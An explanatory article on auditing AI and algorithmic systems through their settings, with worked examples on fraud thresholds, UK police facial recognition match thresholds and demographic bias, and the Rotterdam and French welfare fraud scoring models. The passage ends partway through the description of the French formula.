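# Auditing AI systems through their settings and tuned parameters

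## Settings, tuned parameters and what an auditor can see

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI audit as a systematic assessment of an AI system, or of how people build and use it, against technical, organisational, legal or ethical criteria. Auditors work in two broad ways. In setting-level inspection, they read the system's code, cut-off values, hand-written rules and instructions, and the numbers inside its models. In behavioural evaluation, they run the system, or watch it in use, and measure its outputs.

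Most published audits evaluate a system's behaviour. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited the code behind the feed of the social network X, cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies, only one of which had inspected source code directly. This is probably largely because anyone with an account can query a public service, while hardly anyone outside a company can read its configuration. Measuring outputs can show that a system behaves in a certain way, but it seldom shows why, or which line of code would have to change.

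### Settings and learned values

An imaginary bank uses a model to screen card payments for fraud. The model takes the amount, place and time of each payment, along with the customer's habits, and returns a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more suspicious payments. The bank blocks any payment that scores 80 or more. An exception rule in the surrounding code lets every pharmacy payment through whatever its score, because the bank does not want to stop customers from getting their prescriptions.

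The 80 and the pharmacy rule are settings. A setting is a value, rule or instruction that people choose and can change without retraining the model. An employee could turn 80 into 70 this afternoon, and the new value would apply to the next payment. The score comes from the model weights, which are the numbers inside the model. Training adjusted them over many past payments until the scores separated fraud from honest spending fairly well. Nobody at the bank picked these numbers, and an auditor would learn almost nothing from reading one on its own. People use "tuning" for both weights and settings, since staff may also try several thresholds on past data before choosing one. The difference is that staff can later change a threshold without retraining the model.

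The bank uses two common kinds of setting, a threshold and a heuristic. A threshold is the score at which a system acts. A heuristic, like the pharmacy rule, is a hand-written rule of thumb in the code around or inside an AI system. Social media feeds also use ranking weights, numbers that set how much each predicted user action, such as a like or a reply, counts in a post's score. Engineers choose these weights, unlike model weights, which training produces. Language models also use a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's message. An auditor can read a system prompt as easily as the pharmacy rule, but a language model may follow its prompt loosely or not at all, whereas code executes a rule literally.

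Hyperparameters, such as the number of passes that training makes over the data, are a borderline case. People choose them, but changing one has no effect until somebody retrains the model, so they fall outside the definition.

For every kind of setting, the default value written in the code may differ from the production value, which the live system uses. An auditor who reads the bank's code might find a default of 70 and never learn that a configuration file replaces it with 80 whenever the service starts.

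### What a threshold fixes and what it leaves open

Suppose the bank handles 10,000 payments in a day, not counting pharmacies, and 100 of them are fraudulent. Of the 9,900 honest payments, 99 score 80 or more and another 396 score between 60 and 79. Of the fraudulent payments, 60 score 80 or more, 30 score between 60 and 79, and 10 score lower.

With the threshold at 80, the bank blocks 159 payments. It stops 60 frauds, misses 40 and raises 99 false alarms. With the threshold at 60, it stops 90 frauds and misses only 10, but it also refuses a payment from 495 honest customers. The scores are the same in both cases. Lowering the threshold stops 30 more frauds but raises 396 more false alarms, and no threshold on these scores would remove both kinds of error.

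Which value is better depends on how much each kind of error costs the bank. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) works out when courts should detain defendants before trial, and the same arithmetic applies to the bank. Let *r* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *b* the benefit of stopping a fraud and *c* the cost of blocking a payment, which the bank bears even if the payment is fraudulent. Blocking yields *rb* − *c* on average and letting the payment through yields nothing, so blocking is worthwhile when *r* is at least *c*/*b*. A court that counts the benefit of preventing a crime as twice the harm of detaining a person should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50 per cent. Moving from 80 to 60 at the bank blocks 426 more payments and stops 30 more frauds, which is worthwhile only if stopping a fraud is worth at least 14 times the cost of a block.

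A threshold can be read this way, as a policy expressed in a single number, only if the score is a probability. The bank's score isn't one, because only 38 per cent of the payments that score 80 or more are fraudulent. An outsider who can see the setting would still misread it by taking "80" to mean "80 per cent sure".

The threshold doesn't give the error rates either. Suppose the bank takes over a second group of customers, who travel often, and applies the same model to them. They also make 10,000 payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, but they often pay from unusual places and at unusual hours. This raises the scores of their honest payments and makes fraud harder to distinguish.

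| Customers | Threshold | Frauds stopped | Misses | False alarms | Honest payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 60 | 40 | 99 | 1% |
| Original | 60 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 5% |
| Travellers | 80 | 40 | 60 | 297 | 3% |
| Travellers | 60 | 75 | 25 | 990 | 10% |

The same threshold of 80 produces three times as many false alarms among the travellers. To calculate error rates from a threshold, an auditor also needs the distribution of scores among the honest and the fraudulent cases, which depends as much on the people being scored as on the system.

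This point was central to the best-known dispute in algorithm auditing, over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. As Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positive rates, and the developer answered that its scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses data from the same Florida county, where 21 per cent of black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences, and shows that a single threshold must then produce different false positive rates. Starting from a shared threshold of 25 per cent, equalising those rates with the least overall loss would require thresholds of 17 per cent for black defendants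 and 31 per cent for white defendants. A difference in error rates is therefore poor evidence that a tool's settings differ between groups. These results don't settle which standard of fairness a court should care about, and arrests are an imperfect record of crime.

Inferring settings from outcomes can fail as well. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) constructs two hypothetical cases of police searches. Each group has the same search rate and hit rate (the share of searches that find something) in both cases, but the thresholds of suspicion differ. Someone who had only the outcomes could not tell which thresholds the police had used.

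The Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary tool used in hundreds of US hospitals, illustrates both problems. It scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed its second version through 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. That measure does not depend on any threshold, so the scores themselves separated patients better in some places than in others. The false-alarm figure also depends on what the auditor counts, even with one threshold and one set of patients. A separate study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, held the threshold at 25 and found that 14.5 per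 cent of alerts were correct when it counted each hospital stay once. When it counted every prediction the model made during a stay, the figure fell to about 4 per cent, or some 24 false alerts for each true one.

Wrongful removals also rise when a platform acts on more content, even if the proportion of correct decisions stays the same, as Meta notes in *False Positive Volume*, a page that explains the measure. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of mistakes among Meta's daily content removals in December 2024 at one to two in ten. Meta then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some error-prone systems and gave others more signals, among other changes. It reported half as many mistakes in the United States by the end of March, but it is impossible to say how much of that fall came from the thresholds.

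### Where settings fall among the kinds of access

What an auditor can find out depends on their access to the system. The usual terms for the kinds of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, auditors choose inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as neuron activations or the probabilities from which a language model samples its next word. White-box access lets them inspect the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it on new examples. Outside-the-box access is separate from these three and covers source code, documentation, hyperparameters, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations.

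Thresholds and exception rules belong with code and deployment details, so under this scheme most settings lie outside the box. An auditor with every weight of the bank's fraud model could compute the score of any payment and still not know that the bank blocks payments at a score of 80. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that white-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access, and that outside-the-box access is separate from all three. An auditor can therefore have either the model or the configuration file without the other.

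Black-box testers face a related difficulty because they cannot study the parts of a system separately. Casper and colleagues describe this problem for filters on a model's inputs and outputs. If a suspicious-looking pharmacy payment goes through, the tester cannot tell whether it got a low score or met the exception rule. Enough test payments would reveal the pattern, provided the tester thought to include pharmacies.

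The term "grey-box" also has a second meaning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) write about investigations after an AI system has caused harm. They use grey-box access to mean access to the deployment surface without the model: logs, the system prompts in force, the documents a model retrieves, records of its actions and the configuration that connects the parts. Their typical grey-box investigator is a company that uses somebody else's model, which they consider the most common position in practice. This category includes deployment settings but not the activations and sampling probabilities of the older definition.

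The forensic scheme fits the invented bank well if the bank rents its fraud model from a vendor. The bank knows the threshold and the pharmacy rule, the vendor knows the weights, and an outside investigator starts with only a list of which payments went through and which did not. Real access is often even more uneven. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention investigators who have logs but no system prompts.

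Writers disagree about how much access regulators have. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat a regulator who arrives after an incident as a black-box investigator, while Vadlamani and colleagues say that government agencies have grey- or white-box access and that academics, civil society and users have black-box access. Vadlamani and colleagues may be describing regulators' formal powers, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun the evidence regulators actually have. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers still decide what access outsiders get to the most advanced AI models, and that this access is often limited to black-box queries.

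Some proposals combine the two dimensions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. An auditor given more access to the model would therefore also learn more about its surroundings. Research on the value of access has mostly focused on the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that the value of deeper access depends on the audit task, but their scale runs from outputs to hidden layers, with documentation and logs only as possible additions.

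### Four grades of inspectability

Access categories describe only the auditor's position, so Bekavac and Mayer devised four classes to describe how much a given piece of released code reveals. They had in mind X's feed code, parts of which call Grok, a proprietary language model, but the classes suit any system with published code.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example from X | Counterpart at the bank |
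|---|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | Logic and values | The formula that scales an account's reputation to a range of 0 to 100 | The pharmacy rule, with the merchant codes written out |
| II, parameter-dependent | Logic, with values set elsewhere | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow: 0.75 by default, but production may override it | The comparison of score and threshold, where a configuration file supplies the threshold |
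| III, interface only | A call and what it returns | The component that attaches Grok's annotations to each post | The request to the vendor's model for a score |
| IV, opaque | A name | The internal table that lists "evergreen" content | A list of "trusted merchants" that the code mentions and never describes |

Bekavac and Mayer use the term "dead-end" for a point where running code depends on a value, model, service or list that is missing from the release. They counted 13 in X's code. A component's class does not show how important it is. For example, anyone can check the reputation formula, but the public cannot see how heavily X's ranking model relies on the result.

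### Three questions for any setting

An auditor who finds a setting, whether in a court file, a code release or a leaked prompt, can ask whether it is legible to an outsider. Classes I and II differ on this point. A visible number can still mislead, as the bank's 80 does for anyone who takes it for a percentage.

An auditor cannot tell from a published setting whether it is the one running. Bekavac and Mayer stress that outsiders cannot confirm that disclosed code is the code in use. In X's case, production values can also differ between groups of users in an experiment, so there may be no single true value to find. Logs, dated configuration records or observation of the live system would be better evidence than a repository.

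Settings differ greatly in how well they predict behaviour. An auditor can use the bank's threshold to predict whether a single payment will be refused if its score is known, but can't predict how many honest customers will have a payment refused without data on the scores. The pharmacy rule needs no such data. Once an auditor has established that the rule is running and that no other check can override it, they can conclude that the fraud screen will block no pharmacy payments, including fraudulent ones.

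## Match thresholds in police facial recognition

Police facial recognition uses a match threshold, which works much like the imaginary bank's cut-off of 80. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, the software scores how closely the face resembles each photograph in a database, and the officer sees only the photographs whose scores reach the threshold. UK police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 because the software produced more false matches for some groups of people than for others, but they lowered it again within weeks.

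### From a photograph to a list of candidates

The software finds the face in the picture and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that should be similar for pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. Comparing two vectors gives a similarity score. According to Grother, who tests face recognition at the US standards agency NIST, the developer's intellectual property lies in the detection, feature extraction and comparison, while the system's owner sets the threshold. A police force can therefore change the threshold without knowing how the software calculates the score.

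Suppose a picture of a burglar scores 0.83 against Adams's custody photograph, 0.78 against Brown's and less against everyone else's. With a threshold of 0.80, the officer sees only Adams. At 0.75 the officer sees both men, and at 0.85 neither. If Adams is the burglar, 0.85 is too high. If the police have never photographed the burglar, Adams and Brown are both innocent, and only 0.85 gives the right answer, an empty list.

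Testers measure these two situations separately. The false positive identification rate is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one candidate above the threshold. The true positive identification rate is how often a search for someone who is in the database returns the right person. The remaining searches for people in the database are misses, or false negatives. As with the bank, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

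Both rates depend on the database, and its size matters most for false positives, because a larger database gives a stranger's face more chances to resemble somebody in it. If each comparison between two different people independently has a probability *p* of passing the threshold, a search of *N* photographs returns at least one false candidate with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When that probability is small, it is close to *Np*, so ten times as many photographs produce about ten times as many false positives. A test of the system that Essex Police use on live video fits this well. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports a false positive rate of 0.017 per cent with 18,000 photographs and 0.002 per cent with 1,800.

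### The test of the national database

UK police forces share a face search tool in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the tool covers about 19 million custody photographs and that forces run around 25,000 searches a month. The algorithm comes from the company Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned a test of it from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, and published the results in December 2025.

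The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors and extras from agencies or teenage police cadets. Each posed for custody-style photographs and for others taken with a smartphone and a digital camera, and nearly all also took selfies. The laboratory hid the volunteers' custody-style photographs among roughly 180,000 real ones, about 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white). It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose custody-style photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not.

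With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it is very good at finding someone who is in the database, at least in clear pictures. But a search without a threshold always returns a candidate, even when the person isn't in the database, so the laboratory repeated its analysis at five thresholds. The table converts the laboratory's false positive rates into searches per 1,000. One search can return several wrong faces, so the number of false candidates may be higher than the number of searches shown.

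| Person searched for | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not in the database: searches per 1,000 with a false candidate** | | | | | |
| Everyone | 0 | 2 | 27 | 131 | 326 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 24 | 116 |
| Asian | 0 | 2 | 40 | 186 | 437 |
| Black | 0 | 6 | 55 | 237 | 510 |
| White women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| Asian women | 0 | 0 | 30 | 209 | 480 |
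| Asian men | 0 | 4 | 53 | 158 | 386 |
| Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| **In the database: searches per 1,000 that found them** | | | | | |
| Everyone | 919 | 974 | 990 | 995 | 998 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false candidates for Black people was well over a hundred times the rate for white people, and Black women accounted for nearly all of it. At the same threshold, 5.2 per cent of searches for people aged 21 to 29 returned a false candidate, compared with 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

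Press reports described the gap between Black women and white women, 99 false matches per 1,000 searches against 1, as a hundredfold difference. That ratio is fragile because the test included 82 white women and ran about ten searches for each, so a rate of 0.1 per cent amounts to roughly one false match. One more would have halved the ratio. The existence of a gap is much more secure, since the laboratory found the differences between ethnic groups highly statistically significant. As the threshold falls to 0.70, the ratio shrinks to about five, while the number of additional false matches for Black women, compared with white women, grows from 98 per 1,000 searches to 567. Quoting only the ratio could therefore make the lower setting look fairer.

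Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but it made the algorithm miss people in some ethnic groups more often than in others. It found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 per cent of the white volunteers and 87 per cent of the Black volunteers. Among Black men, it found 83 per cent.

A false match in this kind of search harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. Candidates mostly belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so the mix of people the police search for also affects which groups appear among the candidates. At a threshold of 0.70, the laboratory estimated that Black women made up 37 per cent of the top false candidates when each group had an equal number of searches. Their share fell to 9 per cent when the laboratory weighted the searches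 to match arrest figures, though they account for only about 1 per cent of those arrests.

None of these rates applies directly to the real tool. The national database holds about a hundred times as many photographs as the test database, which should raise false positives at any given threshold. It probably also has a very different mix of people. If custody photographs follow the arrest figures, the real database has about six times as many Black women as the test database and over 400 times as many white men. White men's false positive rate could therefore rise far more than Black women's, which could make the gap between them narrower than in the test. CCTV pictures are also often of lower quality than the volunteers' photographs. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality and that police may have to adjust the threshold to the kind of picture they have.

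### Why the police lowered the threshold again

Police chiefs learned of the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. It reports that the council heard the findings in September 2024, raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, and reversed the decision the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later official inspection, dates both the announcement of the higher threshold and the reversal to November 2024.

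The forces had complained that the tool was producing too few leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. The council accepts in its documents that the change made the tool fairer by race, age and sex, but describes a serious loss of operational effectiveness. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked in reply whether the technology is useful only to those who accept its biases. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and pointed out that false matches waste police time.

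The Home Office's defence relies on the checks made after the search. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer checks again, and a match counts as intelligence that needs corroboration, never as evidence. A high threshold may lose the only lead in a case, while a low one mostly takes up some of officers' time if those checks work.

The two percentages can't settle the argument because they don't show how many of the lost leads included the right person. Out of every 1,000 searches, 420 that would have given an officer a face now gave none. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 per cent of the correct matches, so if police pictures were as good as the volunteers', most of the lost leads would have been false. Police pictures are usually worse, which lowers the scores of real matches, so more of those would have been lost too. According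 to Biometric Update's summary of the inspection, successful matches fell along with false ones, but the summary gives no numbers. The inspectors also found that forces couldn't clearly show that the searches had improved their performance, which weakens the claim that the higher threshold did serious damage.

Others outside the police learned of the bias late. Ministers first heard of it in October 2024, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, was in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies throughout. But in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before and called this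 disappointing.

### What changed in 2026

The police kept the algorithm but reissued training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a replacement from Idemia. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it expected the new algorithm to be in use during 2026. By November 2026 the date had slipped to 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. By then the government was also promising a law on police facial recognition and an independent body with the power to pause deployments.

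Upgrading the existing software might have helped sooner. The police were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and its vendor, Cognitec, claimed in the trade press that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

In March the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all forces to test routinely for bias, whether from the technology, the training data or the choice of people on a watchlist. In November the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its inspection of these searches, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. It calls the technology a valuable tool where forces use it properly, but says that some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate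 a match. This is a problem for the Home Office, whose case for the lower threshold depends on corroboration. The campaign group Big Brother Watch responded that police should not keep using the algorithm "at biased settings" with so few safeguards.

Some false matches have led to arrests. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old from Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police's software had matched him to CCTV footage of the burglary, but he says he has never visited the city. A single case can show that the human checks failed, but not whether a higher threshold would have prevented the match or whether the software fails more often for people like him.

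### Live cameras at different thresholds

Live facial recognition reverses the search, using cameras to scan passers-by and software to compare each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. A false match therefore affects the person in front of the camera. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist who is suing the Metropolitan Police, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after a false match while he proved his identity.

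The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NEC's NeoFace software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, false positives increased and a statistically significant imbalance against Black people appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The Metropolitan Police say the laboratory found the system balanced by ethnicity and sex at the thresholds they use, which were at least 0.60 at first and have been 0.64 since July 2024. South Wales Police also use 0.64, and their policy requires a full written rationale for anything lower. Forces can lower a threshold without asking a judge, as the Labour MP Dawn Butler has pointed out (Biometric Update, *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*).

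In its later report on the national database, the laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At a high threshold there are so few false matches that even a real difference could fail to reach significance. The laboratory makes a similar point about the Cognitec algorithm at 0.85, where the differences were too small to assess. A "balanced" result of this kind shows that few people are falsely matched, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining errors fall evenly across groups.

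Results from street use are also encouraging on false alarms. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. POST gives the threshold as 0.6, but the force's own report gives 0.64 for the same period, so official documents differ even on a setting that the police publish. The alert figures also leave out people on the watchlist who walked past undetected, because nobody knows how many there were.

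To count those misses, a tester has to know who is walking past, and two tests of the Essex system, Corsight's Apollo 4, produced very different results. The laboratory's 2026 evaluation found that it recognised 89 per cent of the people it should have. A Cambridge study put the figure at 50.7 per cent at a threshold of 55, which Essex Police have used since August 2024. The two tests also reached different conclusions about bias. The laboratory found no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 or 63, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*.

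Different conditions may account for some of this. The laboratory reused the method and dataset of its 2023 test, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) notes that accuracy depends on the operational environment as well as the threshold. Essex Police could not have predicted from the threshold of 55 alone whether they would find nine in ten of the people on their watchlist or only half.

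### What the threshold alone could have told an auditor

The dispute over which threshold a test should use predates these studies. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union compared photographs of members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs using Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of the members. The group had used the default threshold of 80 per cent, and Amazon responded that police should use a higher one. The test showed what a police force would get if it never changed the default. Amazon's objection was reasonable, but it didn't show that forces had changed the setting. Settling the dispute would have required finding out which thresholds the police were using.

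In the UK, the error rates at five thresholds are public, but the threshold police use is secret. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to disclose it. According to the Home Office's summary, the test found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting police use. The laboratory's figure was 97.4 per cent at 0.85, 99.0 at 0.80 and higher below that, so the setting was probably about 0.80 or lower. Within that range, error rates still vary widely. The share of searches for Black women that return a false candidate rises from about one in ten at 0.80 to seven in ten at 0.70.

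An auditor who knew only that the threshold was 0.80 would have missed the bias, because it arises in the scores, as it did with the bank's travellers. They could have said that every search faced the same cut-off and that no rule in the settings treated Black women differently. NIST explains that a system usually has one fixed threshold because it cannot adjust itself to the person in the picture. The auditor also could not have predicted that a higher threshold would cut the share of searches with a possible match by three quarters.

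They could not even have said whether 0.80 was strict, because each algorithm has its own scale. Essex Police use 55 with Corsight's software, and the laboratory's report on the Idemia replacement discusses thresholds of 3052 and 3981. The Home Office says that the replacement "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". That claim covers only some settings, so whoever installs the software will have to choose one of them.

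Measuring the error rates required faces with known identities. In ordinary police work, an empty list of matches may mean that the suspect has never been arrested or that the software missed them, and the search log looks the same in both cases. The laboratory knew the right answer to every search, and the volunteers had stated their own ethnicity and sex, so the laboratory could measure the bias with only black-box access.

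The test covered only the list of candidates, not how officers review it. Finding out how many false candidates became suspects would require records of what the officers did next, and those records are poor. Forces must audit 1 per cent of their searches, but according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, 22 forces sent in incomplete audit returns or none, and another seven had not appointed an auditor. The inspectors could not be certain whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

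## Welfare fraud scoring models in Rotterdam, France and Amsterdam

Police forces can change the threshold of their face search software, but only the vendor knows how it calculates a score. Some welfare agencies have let outsiders see how they score people who receive or apply for benefits. The agencies check the people with the highest scores. Reporters obtained Rotterdam's complete model, a campaign group obtained old versions of the French formula, and Amsterdam built a model that people could read directly.

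### How reporters obtained Rotterdam's model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. Between 2017 and 2021, the city ranked them using a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-ranked people. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper, according to an article for the Pulitzer Center, and a city alderman had said there was no bias in the model's input or output.

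Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes in its *Methodology* how it got the model. It spent nearly two years on freedom of information requests to governments across Europe, and Rotterdam released more than any other agency. The city first released the code that trained the model, a list of the variables with their relative importance, some performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. Over the following year it added descriptions of the variables and finally the trained model file.

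The city refused to hand over the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The web file behind the charts turned out to contain the real records, without names or postcodes. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are far less forthcoming. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published their findings in March 2023, well over a year after the city stopped using the model.

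### Why the list of variables was not enough

Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. A tree is a set of questions about a person, such as whether they are female. Each answer determines the next question, and the person receives a number at the end of the path. Rotterdam used 500 trees with up to nine questions each, and training fitted each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model added up a person's 500 numbers and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that they had broken the rules, deliberately or not.

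The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, languages and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. The list shows what the city thought acceptable to use, but not how any input affected the score. For example, a decision tree might first split people by whether they have children and add 0.02 to every parent's score. For everyone else, it might add 0.05 if they are under 30 and subtract 0.03 if they aren't. Being under 30 would then raise a childless person's score by 0.08 but make no difference to a parent's. Another tree might reverse the pattern.

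The city's ranking of variables by importance put age first, with nearly three times the influence of the next variable. But such rankings usually measure only how much a variable matters, not whether it raises or lowers the score, so the reporters could not have learned from this one whether the model penalised the young or the old.

The model file was valuable mainly because the reporters could run it. Someone could in principle read the trees directly, and the one drawn in an online reconstruction, *rotterdam risk scores*, is easy enough to follow. But the model has 500 trees with up to nine questions each, or as many as 4,500 questions in total, and a person's score depends on their path through every tree.

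### Running the model on altered people

To find the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the training data. They set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, left all other characteristics unchanged, and scored both. If *f* is the model and *c* is a person's other characteristics, the effect of gender on that person's score is *f*(woman, *c*) − *f*(man, *c*). Averaging this over all the records gives the overall effect. The reporters also counted how many people in each copy fell in the high-risk group. Like the city's code, they set the cutoff for this group at the score that marked off the top 10 per cent.

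| What the reporters changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Age | Average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559, and was higher for younger people |
| Man to woman | Average score rose by almost 0.02; women were 1.25 times as likely to reach the high-risk group |
| Passed the Dutch language requirement 720 days ago to not passed | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Good to poor Dutch on all language variables | 2.2 times as likely |
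| Single Dutch man to migrant mother | More than 5 times as likely |

Changing one characteristic at a time also separates its effect from the effects of characteristics that often accompany it. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from other variables associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The effects also depended on one another, as in the invented tree. Being a woman added 0.022 to the average score of people without children and 0.018 to the average score of people with children.

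These tests needed realistic profiles of people as well as a working model. The reporters found more than 130 rules linking the variables (a person with two children must also count as a parent, for example), and a made-up profile that broke these rules could get a meaningless score. Some altered profiles were still odd, such as those of people over 60 with young children. Without the records the city accidentally released, the reporters would have had to guess most of the 315 values for each person.

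There is strong evidence that language and age changed people's scores, but much weaker evidence on whether those scores were wrong. The city withheld the outcomes of past investigations, so the reporters could not compare error rates between groups. People with poor Dutch may have broken reporting rules more often because the rules were harder for them to understand. Even an accurate score could be unlawful, since the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

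The training data was also unrepresentative. Many people were in it because of anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups, and about half of the records were labelled as violations, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample. Only 52 people in the data, or 0.4 per cent, were under 27, compared with about 7 per cent of the city's recipients, so there was very little evidence about the age group that the model's most important variable counted against. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing".

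The code also contained a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed that it had never used the script, but an auditor who had only the code might have counted it as a safeguard. The city found bias in other internal tests and changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. It accepted the reporters' overall findings.

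### Old versions of the French formula

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, pays benefits to 13.8 million households and scores them every month to find overpayments, most of which come from mistakes rather than fraud. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, asked for the source code, which French law treats as an administrative document that anyone may request. CNAF refused, arguing that fraudsters who knew the criteria could put together files to avoid them.

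The group appealed to the commission that advises on access to official documents. In December 2022 the commission concluded that CNAF should release old versions of the code but could withhold the one in use, according to the group's lawyer, Bastien Le Querrec, in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*. CNAF first sent code with nearly all the variable names blacked out. In 2023 it supplied two readable versions, which La Quadrature du Net dates to 2010–2014 and 2014–2018. It hid six variables in the first and three in the second. Le Querrec says CNAF was still using the hidden criteria.

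La Quadrature du Net found that low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum income benefit all raised a household's score. It invented five families with two children each and calculated their scores. The well-off family scored far lower than the families on minimum income or with a disabled parent in work. The group had no real records, so it made up about thirty values for each family, and it presents the scores as indicative only. The signs of the coefficients are much firmer evidence, since anyone can read them in the code.

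### From coefficients to a score

The French formula is a logistic regression, which is far easier to read than 500 trees. It starts from a constant and adds a coefficient for each characteristic of the household:

*z* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Here each *x* is 1 if the characteristic applies and 0 if it doesn't. The formula then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

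The coefficients are model weights because they come from fitting the model to past cases, but they can be printed on a few pages. In the older formula, they ranged from −0.81 to +0.89, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale.

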